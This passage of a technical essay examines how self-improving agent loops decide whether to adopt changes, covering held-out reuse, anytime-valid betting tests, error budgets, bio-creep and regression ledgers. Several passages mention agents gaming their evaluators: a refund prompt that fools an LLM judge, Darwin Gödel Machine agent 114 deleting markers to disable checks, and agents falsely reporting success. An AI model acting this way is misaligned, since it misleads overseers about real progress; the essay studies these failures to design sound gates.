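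In another DeepSeek run, a held-out gate let through an apparent decline. The gate accepted any rewrite that did at least as well as the current agent on the 20 validation tasks. The run ended with an evolved instruction in place, but success on the reserved tasks had fallen by 22.5 points. The unchanged agent's success fell by 10 points in the corresponding run, so noise may account for some of the loss.

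### The clinical-notes judge

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used GEPA to improve a judge that reads the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note of it. The judge should flag notes that leave out something important. In their first search, the winning prompt wrongly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes (9.1%). On unseen data, it wrongly flagged complete notes in 49 of 224 judgments (21.9%). It flagged 23.0% of the notes with an omission, so it could barely distinguish them from complete notes.

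Luck alone could explain why the prompt did worse on the second measurement. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9% would raise two or fewer false alarms on 22 notes about one time in nine. That search had a pool of 21 candidate prompts, so it had many chances to find one that scored this well by luck.

In a later, more careful search, Fox and colleagues split the consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for accepting or rejecting candidates, and 47 for a single final test. They measured how often the judge scored a flawed note below an intact copy of the same note, counting ties as half. One winning prompt, for a part of the system that checks facts one at a time, gained 5.2 points on the 20 acceptance consultations but scored 2.3 points lower than the prompt it started from on the final 47. The gain came from 8 wins against 3 losses, which the researchers regarded as indistinguishable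 from noise (p = 0.23).

The prompt that won the first search later proved useful. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the search had run every candidate with the model's extended reasoning switched off, which left no room for that procedure. With reasoning on and a new threshold for raising a flag, the same prompt caught 36.9% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, while the best of eight conventional judge designs caught 8.3% at a similar false-alarm rate. A held-out score applies only to the test conditions, so a gate that gives candidates less compute than the deployed system uses may reject a good one.

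### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

Fox and colleagues used their last 47 consultations for one final test, but an evolution loop may reuse the same held-out cases hundreds of times. Each use makes the next score slightly less trustworthy, even if the proposer never reads a case.

The reason is that scores carry information about the answers. Suppose a held-out set has 400 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 lists of random answers and sees only each list's score. Some lists will score a little above half and others a little below. If the person reverses every answer in the low-scoring lists, each of the 100 lists will match the hidden answers about 52% of the time. A majority vote across them will then score about 66% on the held-out set but 50% on new questions. With 400 lists, the vote will score about 79% on the held-out set and still 50% on new questions.

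A loop that revises prompts overfits the held-out set by accident, though much less efficiently than a method designed to cheat. It keeps the changes that raised the held-out score and builds on them. Some of those changes helped only because they suited the particular cases in the set, and their effects accumulate.

If all k candidates exist before anyone sees a score, the damage is limited. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives this bound on the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε:

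2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 400 cases and 100 candidates, all the scores are within about 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. With 10,000 candidates, the margin grows only to about 13 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that this guarantee fails once each new candidate can depend on earlier scores. The paper studies machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions to a public leaderboard. If the leaderboard reports every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions can produce ten times the error.

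A held-out set stays reliable for longer if each check against it reveals less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a procedure called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out set. For each candidate, it compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that. If not, the candidate has overfitted, and the procedure returns the held-out average with carefully calibrated random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

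The same paper gives a simpler argument. If the answers so far fit into b bits, at most 2ᵇ different histories could have led to the next candidate. A bound that holds for one fixed history then holds for all of them, with a chance of failure at most 2ᵇ times as large. A gate can keep b small by hiding the scores and reporting only whether it accepted the candidate. Over 100 rounds with at most three acceptances, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers, compared with about 10³⁰ if any number of acceptances were allowed. A gate that rarely accepts a candidate can therefore reuse the same test set for more rounds.

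Blum and Hardt's Ladder also limits the information it releases. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and it rounds what it publishes. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80% and the margin is two points. A submission that scores 81% leaves the published figure at 80%, and one that scores 84.4% changes it to 84%. Entrants can't learn from small fluctuations because they never see them. For k submissions and n cases, the worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k. No method can do better than the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even when all the submissions are fixed in advance.

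These guarantees are more useful for long searches than for small test sets. With 100 submissions and 400 cases, the Ladder's error bound is about 0.23 times an unknown constant, so it guarantees very little to a team with a few hundred cases. The worst case may also be rare. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions to a real Kaggle competition, they found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. However, an automated loop that keeps whatever scores higher may overfit more than those entrants, who were trying to win on a hidden final set and so had reason to avoid overfitting the leaderboard.

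Running several searches against one held-out set brings back some of the risk of overfitting to it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when entrants hold several accounts, the number of cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. By the same reasoning, a team that runs ten loops against one validation set needs about ten times as many cases to keep the same guarantee.

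OpsHarness draws a new test sample before every evolution step. It groups the accumulated diagnoses by fault type and date, then samples from across the groups, leaving out the cases that inspired the proposed change. This keeps changes from being fitted to one fixed test set over many rounds, and it keeps the sample current as the system's faults change. The method works because on-call engineers supply the true cause after each incident. A team without this source of labels would have to pay people to label more cases.

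Resampling only partly solves the problem. By default, the sample is only as large as the batch of diagnoses behind the proposal, so the score is still noisy. The samples are all drawn from one accumulated history, so old cases can be drawn again. When a proposal fails, Huang and colleagues also give the failing cases to the proposer as new lessons and allow up to three rounds of refinement. If the revised proposal is then tested on the same sample, the proposer has already seen some of the test cases.

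### New cases, same evaluator

All these remedies protect the cases but don't change the evaluator, so a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator will usually score just as well on new cases.

In Wahi's notation, with J for the true average reward, Ĵ for the measured one and g = Ĵ − J for the evaluator's average error, the measured advantage of a candidate c′ over the incumbent c has two parts:

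Ĵ(c′) − Ĵ(c) = [J(c′) − J(c)] + [g(c′) − g(c)]

A larger or fresher held-out set gives a better estimate of the left-hand side, but even unlimited new cases wouldn't separate the two parts on the right.

The refund agent illustrates the difference, with made-up scores out of 100 from a judge that rewards satisfied customers.

| Prompt | Judge's score, training cases | Judge's score, new cases | Correct outcomes, new cases |
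|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Copies order numbers from the training cases | 92 | 79 | 79 |
| Promises every customer a refund | 92 | 92 | 55 |
| Adds the rule on damaged goods | 87 | 86 | 86 |

The held-out gate correctly rejects the prompt that copied order numbers, but it promotes the prompt that promises everyone a refund over the one that really improves the agent. The fall from 92 to 79 reveals the copying, but the false promises cause no such fall. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 would have passed in the same way, because deleting the markers disabled the check on every coding task, old or new.

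The clinical judges have a measured flaw of this kind. When Fox and colleagues added or altered something in a note, eight judge designs scored it below the intact copy 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When they removed something, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of AI-written notes. If a team used one of these judges to evolve its note-writing prompt, a prompt that produced shorter notes would give the judge fewer statements to fault, and the judge would seldom detect what was missing. The score would rise on the training consultations and on new ones, however many the team tested.

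The best-performing gates in this section had evaluators that were harder to fool. RSEA used success signals from its simulated environments, Liu and colleagues ran each script against hidden tests, and OpsHarness used causes that engineers or benchmark designers had established. These results support held-out selection when something outside the model determines success. They are much weaker evidence for a gate whose only evaluator is a language-model judge.

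Liu and colleagues also tested their system without that outside signal. The system normally uses hidden tests, regardless of what the agent reports, to decide whether an attempt succeeded. When they turned this off and reprocessed 24 failed attempts, 12 produced at least one note that the system wrongly marked as verified because the agent had reported success. A different sample of 24 failures would not have corrected the agent's reports.

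Held-out cases can expose an exploit if a second evaluator scores them by a different method from the one that guided the search. Fox and colleagues did something similar when they compared their best conventional judge with a pipeline that checks notes fact by fact. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the two disagreed and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The physician was an author of the study but didn't know which verdict came from which system.

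## The case for treating promotion as a statistical test

Even a sound evaluator gives noisy scores, and in a loop that runs for hundreds of rounds, a candidate can beat the incumbent by chance in any of them. ZayxShawn compares the greedy rule to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever ones look significant. Each comparison between a candidate and the incumbent is in effect a statistical test, but the greedy rule sets no standard of evidence and doesn't correct for the number of tests.

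Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the two get different results on ten of 40 test cases. The greedy rule promotes the candidate if it wins at least six of those ten, which happens 38% of the time. A loop that tried 100 such candidates, each on fresh cases, would change the agent about 38 times without improving it. A conventional test at the 5% level requires nine wins out of ten, and only about one of the 100 candidates would pass.

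The conventional test requires the team to fix the number of cases in advance. Too few will miss real improvements, and too many will waste runs on candidates whose quality is already obvious. If the gate instead checks after every case and stops as soon as the result looks significant, the error rate climbs above 5%. PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, uses an "anytime-valid" test, which stays valid however often the gate checks the result.

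### The betting test

PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets that the candidate is better.

1. The gate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same case. If both succeed or both fail, it moves on, because the case doesn't help to tell them apart.
3. If only the candidate is right, the gate multiplies its wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, it multiplies its wealth by 0.5.
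4. If the wealth reaches 20, the gate promotes the candidate immediately. If the cases run out first, the incumbent stays.

Only the discordant pairs, the cases on which exactly one version is right, affect the outcome. Write E for the wealth, λ for the fraction of it that the gate stakes on each pair, and w for the result, which is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it loses. The update is:

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

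PACE sets λ to 0.5. It promotes when wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the probability of error at or below α. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20.

The threshold works because a gambler can't expect to make money in a fair game. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each discordant pair is at best a fair coin toss. A fair toss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so the average wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts such a game with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) illustrates this with a gambler who hopes to turn one unit into the casino's entire capital.

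If 100 gamblers each start a fair game with 1 and stop if they reach 20, they hold 100 between them on average. This means that on average at most five can reach 20, because more than five would hold over 100 by themselves. This limit holds no matter when the wealth is checked, so the gate can check it after every case. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) uses the same reasoning to justify rejecting a hypothesis, because so much wealth would have been very unlikely if the hypothesis were true.

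Eight straight wins are enough for promotion, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. Each loss halves the wealth, and making up for it takes nearly two more wins.

| Losses so far | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

In the refund shop, the incumbent resolved 80 of 100 recorded conversations and a candidate resolved 84, so the greedy rule would promote the candidate. If the candidate fixed four conversations and broke none, its wealth would end at about 5, below the 20 needed for promotion, and the gate would keep the incumbent. If it fixed thirteen and broke nine, its wealth would end at 0.38 and would approach 20 along the way only if most of the wins came first.

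The fixed stake makes the test poor at detecting small improvements. At this stake, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 60% of them is better than the incumbent, but its wealth tends to shrink. It can still be promoted after an early run of wins, but promotion becomes less likely with each additional case.

### PACE against the greedy rule

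ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the models solved school mathematics problems under a system prompt, and a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The gate used the same 40 development cases in every round. ZayxShawn used another 120 audit cases, withheld from the gate, to identify which promoted edits were false commits.

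In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained an instruction that badly hurt the model's performance. Deleting it gave a large, known improvement, which the gate had to distinguish from many noisy edits. Over five seeds, the greedy rule made about three changes per run, of which 42% were false with the 1.5B model and 30% with the 3B model. PACE made exactly one change per run, and it was always the real improvement.

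In the other set of runs, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied between attempts. Over three seeds, the greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labeled 72% to 100% of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the 3B model lost none. PACE made at most one change in any set of three runs.

These results support the diagnosis more strongly than they support this particular test. A conventional paired test on a fixed number of cases also made exactly one change per run when there was a planted improvement, and fewer than one when there wasn't. The main benefit therefore came from requiring evidence at all. Betting let the gate stop early, so it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

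Finding no false commits is also a weak test of the 5% limit. With only 40 cases, there may be few discordant pairs. If there are ten, a worthless candidate can pass only by winning the first eight, which has a probability of 1 in 256, or 0.4%. The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect because it raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 57 points. When ZayxShawn weakened the harmful instruction so that deleting it gained only 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of its changes were harmful.

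In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested PACE and several other rules in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, which supports the premise that most proposals don't help. But none of the stricter rules reliably produced a better final agent than the greedy rule. The decline that ZayxShawn reported under the greedy rule appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones.

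Their loops did not meet the conditions of PACE's guarantee, which covers one fixed candidate tested on fresh cases. Each round produced four rewrites, the gate tested the best of them, and the same cases were reused for many rounds. The greedy rule may also become stricter as a run goes on, because an incumbent whose score was inflated by luck is harder to beat. Hu and Tang's data are consistent with this explanation but don't show that it is the cause.

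ZayxShawn's accuracy figures are closer to Hu and Tang's conclusion than the false-commit rates suggest. With the planted improvement, the 1.5B model gained 57 points under both rules. The 3B model gained 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy rule, but the greedy result varied so much between seeds that five runs aren't enough to establish a difference. There is good evidence that a test prevents needless changes, but much weaker evidence that it produces a more accurate agent. Preventing needless changes matters most at deployment, where each change takes time to review and may break cases that used to work.

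Hu and Tang also question the use of a fixed error level. If the aim is to maximize the expected improvement from one decision, the right threshold depends on how good proposals usually are. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal, s the spread of true effects around that average, and e the standard error of a measured gain. In a simple model with independent errors, the gate should promote the best candidate if its measured gain exceeds:

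τ = −μ × e²/s²

Suppose the average proposal lowers accuracy by 3 points and the standard error is 5 points. If true effects have a spread of 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, close to the 8.2 points for a 5% test. If the spread is 6 points, the threshold falls to 2.1 because a measured gain is more likely to be real, and the 5% test would reject many changes worth making. However, a team needs pilot runs to estimate the average μ and the spread s. A gate that Hu and Tang calibrated in this way still didn't beat the greedy rule over whole runs.

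### From one candidate to a whole run

Even with a 5% error limit for each candidate, the chance of a false commit over a whole run can be much higher. A loop that tests 100 worthless candidates will make up to five false commits on average. If the tests are independent and each has the full 5% error, the chance of at least one false commit is over 99%. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately. A variant that corrected for error across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the planted improvement.

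In reinforcement learning, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) had already considered how to replace a working policy, such as a rule for choosing which advertisement to show each visitor, without risking a worse one. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm searches for a promising policy on a fifth of the data and reserves the rest for a single test of that policy. If the test can't establish that the policy meets the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

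The reserved data can support only one test at the stated error rate, δ. Testing two policies on it and accepting either one that passes could raise the error to 2δ. Thomas and colleagues also gave a version that repeats the whole procedure to produce a series of improvements, and stated that its error over k repetitions was at most 2δ. Thomas corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017). At δ = 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 repetitions.

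The limit is a worst case, and the measured error rates were much lower. In a standard control problem, fewer than 0.6% of tests wrongly declared a policy safe, and in the other two applications none did. A long-running loop that needs a guarantee for the whole run must still allow less error per test.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine and its error budget

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. Nobody can produce such a proof for a typical prompt edit. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the total error over all the changes a system ever makes.

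Let attempt k be the kth time the gate opens a confirmation test, and let αₖ be the error that the gate allows for it, fixed before the test begins. The theorem has two conditions:

- If the candidate in attempt k is no better than the incumbent, the chance of promoting it is at most αₖ, given everything that happened before the attempt.
- The allowances α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … add up to at most δ.

Then the probability that the gate ever makes a false commit is at most δ.

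The chance of a false commit at attempt k is at most αₖ, so the chance of at least one false commit is at most the sum of the αₖ. This holds even if the attempts are not independent and the proposer uses everything it has learned from earlier ones. If the measure of performance stays fixed and promotions are the only changes, the agent's true performance also never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

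Nobody knows in advance how many attempts an open-ended loop will make, so the allowances must shrink fast enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. One schedule that Wu and colleagues use is:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighboring terms cancel and the first K allowances add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than δ. Applying the schedule to PACE's betting rule with δ = 5% gives these requirements.

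| Attempt | Error allowed | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 600 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 32,800 | 26 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The tenth attempt needs 19 straight wins, compared with eight under PACE's fixed threshold. The requirement rises slowly after that because each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5. However, 40 test cases will rarely contain 26 discordant pairs.

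A team can slow this growth by sending fewer candidates to the gate. The budget covers only confirmation attempts, not candidates the loop discards during its search. For example, the team could let its loop try 200 prompts a month by any rule, then send only the winner to the gate to be tested on cases the search never used. It would reach its tenth confirmation attempt after ten months. Thomas and colleagues' single reserved test follows the same logic.

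The guarantee also requires that failed and interrupted attempts count against the budget and that restarting the loop does not reset the count. The evaluator, the confirmation cases, the test and the record of budget used must be beyond the candidate's reach. Wu and colleagues call these the "protected verification layer". An agent that could edit this layer could pass without improving, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 did.

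*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar accounting to changes in an agent's prompts, code and tools. Its Two-Gate rule also limits how much a change may disturb tasks that already worked. If the error limits for all steps sum to no more than the run's limit, the guaranteed gains from successive promotions accumulate, even when later changes depend on earlier ones.

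### Two thousand simulated runs

Wu and colleagues compared promotion rules on a task for which they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program computed integrals numerically, and the loop adjusted one setting, the number of intervals into which the program divided each problem. They measured performance as the share of 36 problems solved to a given accuracy, and they simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

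Under the first rule, the loop adopted any candidate that beat the incumbent on eight sampled problems. The second used those eight problems only for screening, then required the candidate to pass a betting test at a 5% error level on up to 1,024 further comparisons. The third used the same screening and test but reduced the error allowance at each attempt.

| Rule | Runs with any false commit | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
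|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with the full budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation removed the errors, but the full budget gave no advantage over testing each candidate at 5%. Screening alone made a harmful change in about three-quarters of the runs, yet finished less than two points behind at about a ninth of the full budget's cost. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter accuracy standard, screening alone made no errors, and all three rules finished with the same success rate.

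They also ran four sets of 2,000 simulations in which proposals could be helpful, harmful or have no effect. False commits occurred in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs with separate 5% tests and in 0.15% to 0.20% with the full budget. Nearly all of this difference came from changes with no effect. With separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

The full budget also rejected more useful changes. It finished with about 4% less total improvement than separate tests when the best proposals brought large gains, and about 74% less when they brought small gains. This was partly because the stake in this betting test was too large for small gains. But even the best possible test, limited to 512 observations at the tenth attempt's error level, would have had only a 15% chance of accepting a candidate that won 55% of its comparisons.

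Separate 5% tests kept the error rate for the whole run below 5% in the simulations, partly because only about four candidates with no effect passed the initial screening in each run. The simulations also checked each test's wealth at just three points, which made the test stricter than its stated level. The error rate would be higher in a loop that tests hundreds of candidates and checks after every case. On this evidence, separate tests are reasonable for a short run, while the full budget makes more sense for a long run in which even one false commit would do serious harm.

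Wu and colleagues also applied the gate to training an image classifier. In the second attempt, the best of three new versions beat the incumbent by 0.43 percentage points on development images. The gate then compared the two on 25,000 fresh random draws from a separate pool. Only the new version was right on 401 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 405. The gate kept the incumbent, although the greedy rule would have replaced it.

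### Bio-creep and the choice of comparison

A gate that requires only that each candidate be "not worse" than the last version can let performance decline, even if it tests every candidate carefully. No test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so the rule must allow a margin, and small losses within that margin can accumulate. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A drug slightly worse than the standard treatment wins approval and becomes the standard for the next drug, which may be slightly worse again.

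Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this risk in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved medical software under rules agreed in advance. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points.

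In one simulation, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule called Reset, which compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, approved about ten versions on average, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72.

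A rule called Baseline, which compares every proposal with the original version, prevents this decline. But once the software has improved, Baseline can approve versions that are better than the original but worse than the one already in use. It did so repeatedly in a second simulation, in which the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.

| Comparison | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals |
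|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version (Reset) | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version (Baseline) | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No updates | 0.788 | 0.697 |

A rule that required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every approved version did well in both simulations. The chip-design agent's gate, with its five-point allowance, had the same weakness as Reset. PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine require a strict improvement over the incumbent, so losses within an allowed margin can't accumulate. But this protects only the measure they test. A gate that tests average accuracy would let the refund agent get steadily worse at handling damaged parcels as long as it improved more on late returns.

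Feng and colleagues also controlled the expected number of bad approvals over time. They noted that a gate with a fixed lifetime error budget never regains what it uses, so it eventually has almost none left for a good proposal. Wu and colleagues later proved that if each attempt can yield only a bounded amount of evidence, such a gate will make only a finite number of promotions, even if improvements never stop coming.

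One of Feng and colleagues' rules restores used allowance after a set period, so it limits errors within that period but not over the software's lifetime. Another restores it whenever an approved version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. Neither rule can limit total error indefinitely without slowing progress considerably. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

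### What the guarantees assume

A test can show that a candidate scores higher, but that is useful only if the score is valid. With enough cases, the prompt that promised every customer a refund would probably pass the betting test even at the hundredth attempt, because the judge preferred it to the incumbent. Wu and colleagues state that no accounting of the error budget can fix a badly chosen objective.

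The cases must also come from the conditions the agent will work in. ZayxShawn notes that PACE can't certify improvements that its development cases don't cover. The evolved prompt that did worse on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints could have passed any test on its validation set.

A team without a supply of new cases can reuse a fixed pool, but the guarantee is narrower. After the loop has settled on a candidate, the gate draws cases from the pool at random with replacement. Wu and colleagues prove that the test then remains valid for accuracy on that pool, even if earlier attempts used some of the same cases. A proposer that has gradually learned the pool could still pass without improving on cases outside it.

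Conditions of use also change over time. Feng and colleagues simulated software whose relative quality varied, so some proposals that were worse on average looked better at certain moments. Their error-controlled rule approved some of these proposals and ended with a specificity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier method controls errors only if the data distribution stays the same. If a shop gets different complaints in its busiest season, a candidate that passes in June may be worse than the incumbent by December.

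An agent can also change its own conditions. If the refund agent becomes stricter, some customers will stop asking for refunds, and the next month's recorded conversations will contain fewer refund requests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most guarantees for learning systems assume tasks and evaluators that don't depend on the system being updated. When an agent produces its own data or tests, those guarantees no longer apply, although their conclusions may still hold.

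Sengupta designed a gate for changes to an agent's prompts and tools. It builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and adds a correction for such effects, but Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run. The improvements in those experiments (four and five more tasks solved out of 52) therefore don't show how well the gate works.

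## The case for replaying past cases to catch regressions

A candidate can pass a strict statistical test and still fail customers whom the incumbent helped, because the test compares averages. Engineers who favor replay would therefore count every case a candidate breaks against it, even if it fixes more cases than it breaks. One of the refund shop's candidates, for example, fixed thirteen conversations and broke nine others.

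Evolution loops are prone to this kind of damage because the proposer mostly reads transcripts of failures, so it has little evidence about which instructions the successes depend on. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that evolves an agent's control code, checks for regressions because an edit to a shared prompt or tool can fix one kind of failure and silently cause another. This happened in OpsHarness, where the proposer's new advice on network faults made previously correct diagnoses wrong.

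Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured such damage under the greedy rule using SkillOpt, a method that repeatedly edits an agent's skill document and keeps any edit that raises the average validation score. The regression rate, which is the share of cases solved by the current document that an accepted edit breaks, ranged from 2.4% to 45.6% across five benchmarks and four models.

### A ledger of wins and regressions

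SAGE keeps SkillOpt's proposer and replaces its gate. The new gate handles each proposed edit as follows.

1. It runs the agent with the current document and with the edited one on the same validation cases.
2. It records a win where only the edited version succeeds, a regression where only the current version succeeds, and a tie everywhere else.
3. It multiplies the regressions by a weight of at least 1 and subtracts them from the wins. The result must be above zero.
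4. It tests whether the wins outnumber the weighted regressions by more than chance would explain.
5. It divides the regressions by the number of cases the current document solves, and rejects the edit if this share exceeds a cap.

PACE's betting test uses the same discordant pairs but weights wins and losses equally. Wang and colleagues argue that breaking a solved case does more harm than missing a new one, because an accepted edit becomes a permanent part of the skill document. But a team can usually restore an old document, so a better argument for weighting losses more heavily is that users already rely on what works.

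The weight also determines how strict the test is. If a share q of the discordant pairs are wins, the average net gain per pair is q − weight × (1 − q). This is zero when:

q = weight / (1 + weight)

The break-even share is therefore 1/2 with a weight of 1 and 2/3 with a weight of 2. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins if the true share equaled the break-even share. With a weight of 1, this is the one-sided exact McNemar test, a standard way to compare two methods on the same cases.

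| Wins | Regressions | Weight | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 13 | 9 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |

The first row is the chance of at least five heads in eight fair coin tosses, which is 93/256, and the last row is (2/3)⁸. Doubling the weight makes the test about ten times harder to pass, even though the edit broke nothing. With a weight of 2, the gate has to rule out a true rate of one regression for every two wins, and eight wins with no regressions are only moderately strong evidence against that rate.

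At a 5% level, each regression must be offset by several extra wins.

| Regressions | Wins needed, weight 1 | Wins needed, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |

Any edit that passes the test at such a level also has a positive net gain, so step 3 adds nothing in practice. The cap, however, can block edits that pass the test. Suppose the current document solves 100 of 200 cases, and an edit solves 40 new ones but breaks 10. With a weight of 2, the net gain is 20 and the p-value is about 0.03, so the edit passes. But it breaks 10% of the cases that the current document solves, so a cap of 5% would block it.

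SAGE's regression rate was lower than the greedy rule's in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and equal in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a benchmark of enterprise questions, the rate was 42.8% under the greedy rule and 0% under SAGE. This measure is biased toward SAGE, because its gate selects edits partly on how few cases they break, and a gate that accepted nothing would also score 0%. The scores of the finished documents are better evidence. SAGE's documents scored highest in all 20 combinations, beating the greedy rule's by an average of 8.73 points. A version with the ledger but no statistical test gained 6.20 points, so most of the benefit came from comparing the documents case by case.

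Hu and Tang found no such advantage for stricter gates when models rewrote their own short instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that their gate helps most where the greedy rule causes many regressions, which might explain the difference. Their results only partly fit this pattern. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE gained 6.3 points on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the greedy rule's regression rate was 2.5%, but only 3.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark, where the rate was 16.6%.

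The results also have no error ranges. Wang and colleagues tuned the weight, the significance level and the cap on held-out data but did not state the values they chose. As with PACE, the test's error limit covers one comparison, not a whole run.

### The Two-Gate rule

Cai and colleagues use a different approach, which calculates how large a gain on failed tasks must be to outweigh any damage to solved ones. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate and J the true average reward. The candidate's advantage has two parts:

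J(c′) − J(c) = L + (1 − Z) × E

L, the contribution from failed tasks, is Z times the average change on them. E is the average change on retained tasks, the ones the incumbent gets right.

The gate does not rely on E being positive. It measures D, the average size of the change on retained tasks, counting gains and losses alike. The average loss cannot be larger than D, so if the gate requires D to be at most an allowance A, then:

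J(c′) − J(c) ≥ L − (1 − Z) × A

Suppose the incumbent fails on 30% of tasks, and the gate allows an average drop of up to 2 points on the other 70%. That drop can lower the overall average by at most 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, so L must exceed 1.4 points. Because L already includes the failure rate, the average gain on the failed tasks must exceed 1.4 / 0.3, or about 4.7 points.

Because an agent's results vary between runs, the same task can belong to both groups. A task that the incumbent solves in 70% of runs counts 70% toward the retained group and 30% toward the failed group.

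The gate has to estimate L, D and Z from samples, so it gives each estimate a margin of error. It accepts a candidate only if the inequality still shows a gain when each estimate takes the value within its margin that is least favorable to the candidate. The theorem limits the probability of adopting a candidate whose true gain is smaller than the calculated one. A team chooses this limit in advance, and a smaller limit requires more data.

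Like the statistical tests, the guarantee assumes that the tasks are representative and do not change in response to the agent. After each promotion, the team must collect new records, because the old ones reflect the previous agent's failures and were used to select its successor. The guarantee also applies only to the measured reward. If the measured reward can differ from the true reward by up to 1 point on any output, the guaranteed gain shrinks by 2 points. If a judge badly overrates false promises of a refund, this correction would eliminate any guaranteed gain.

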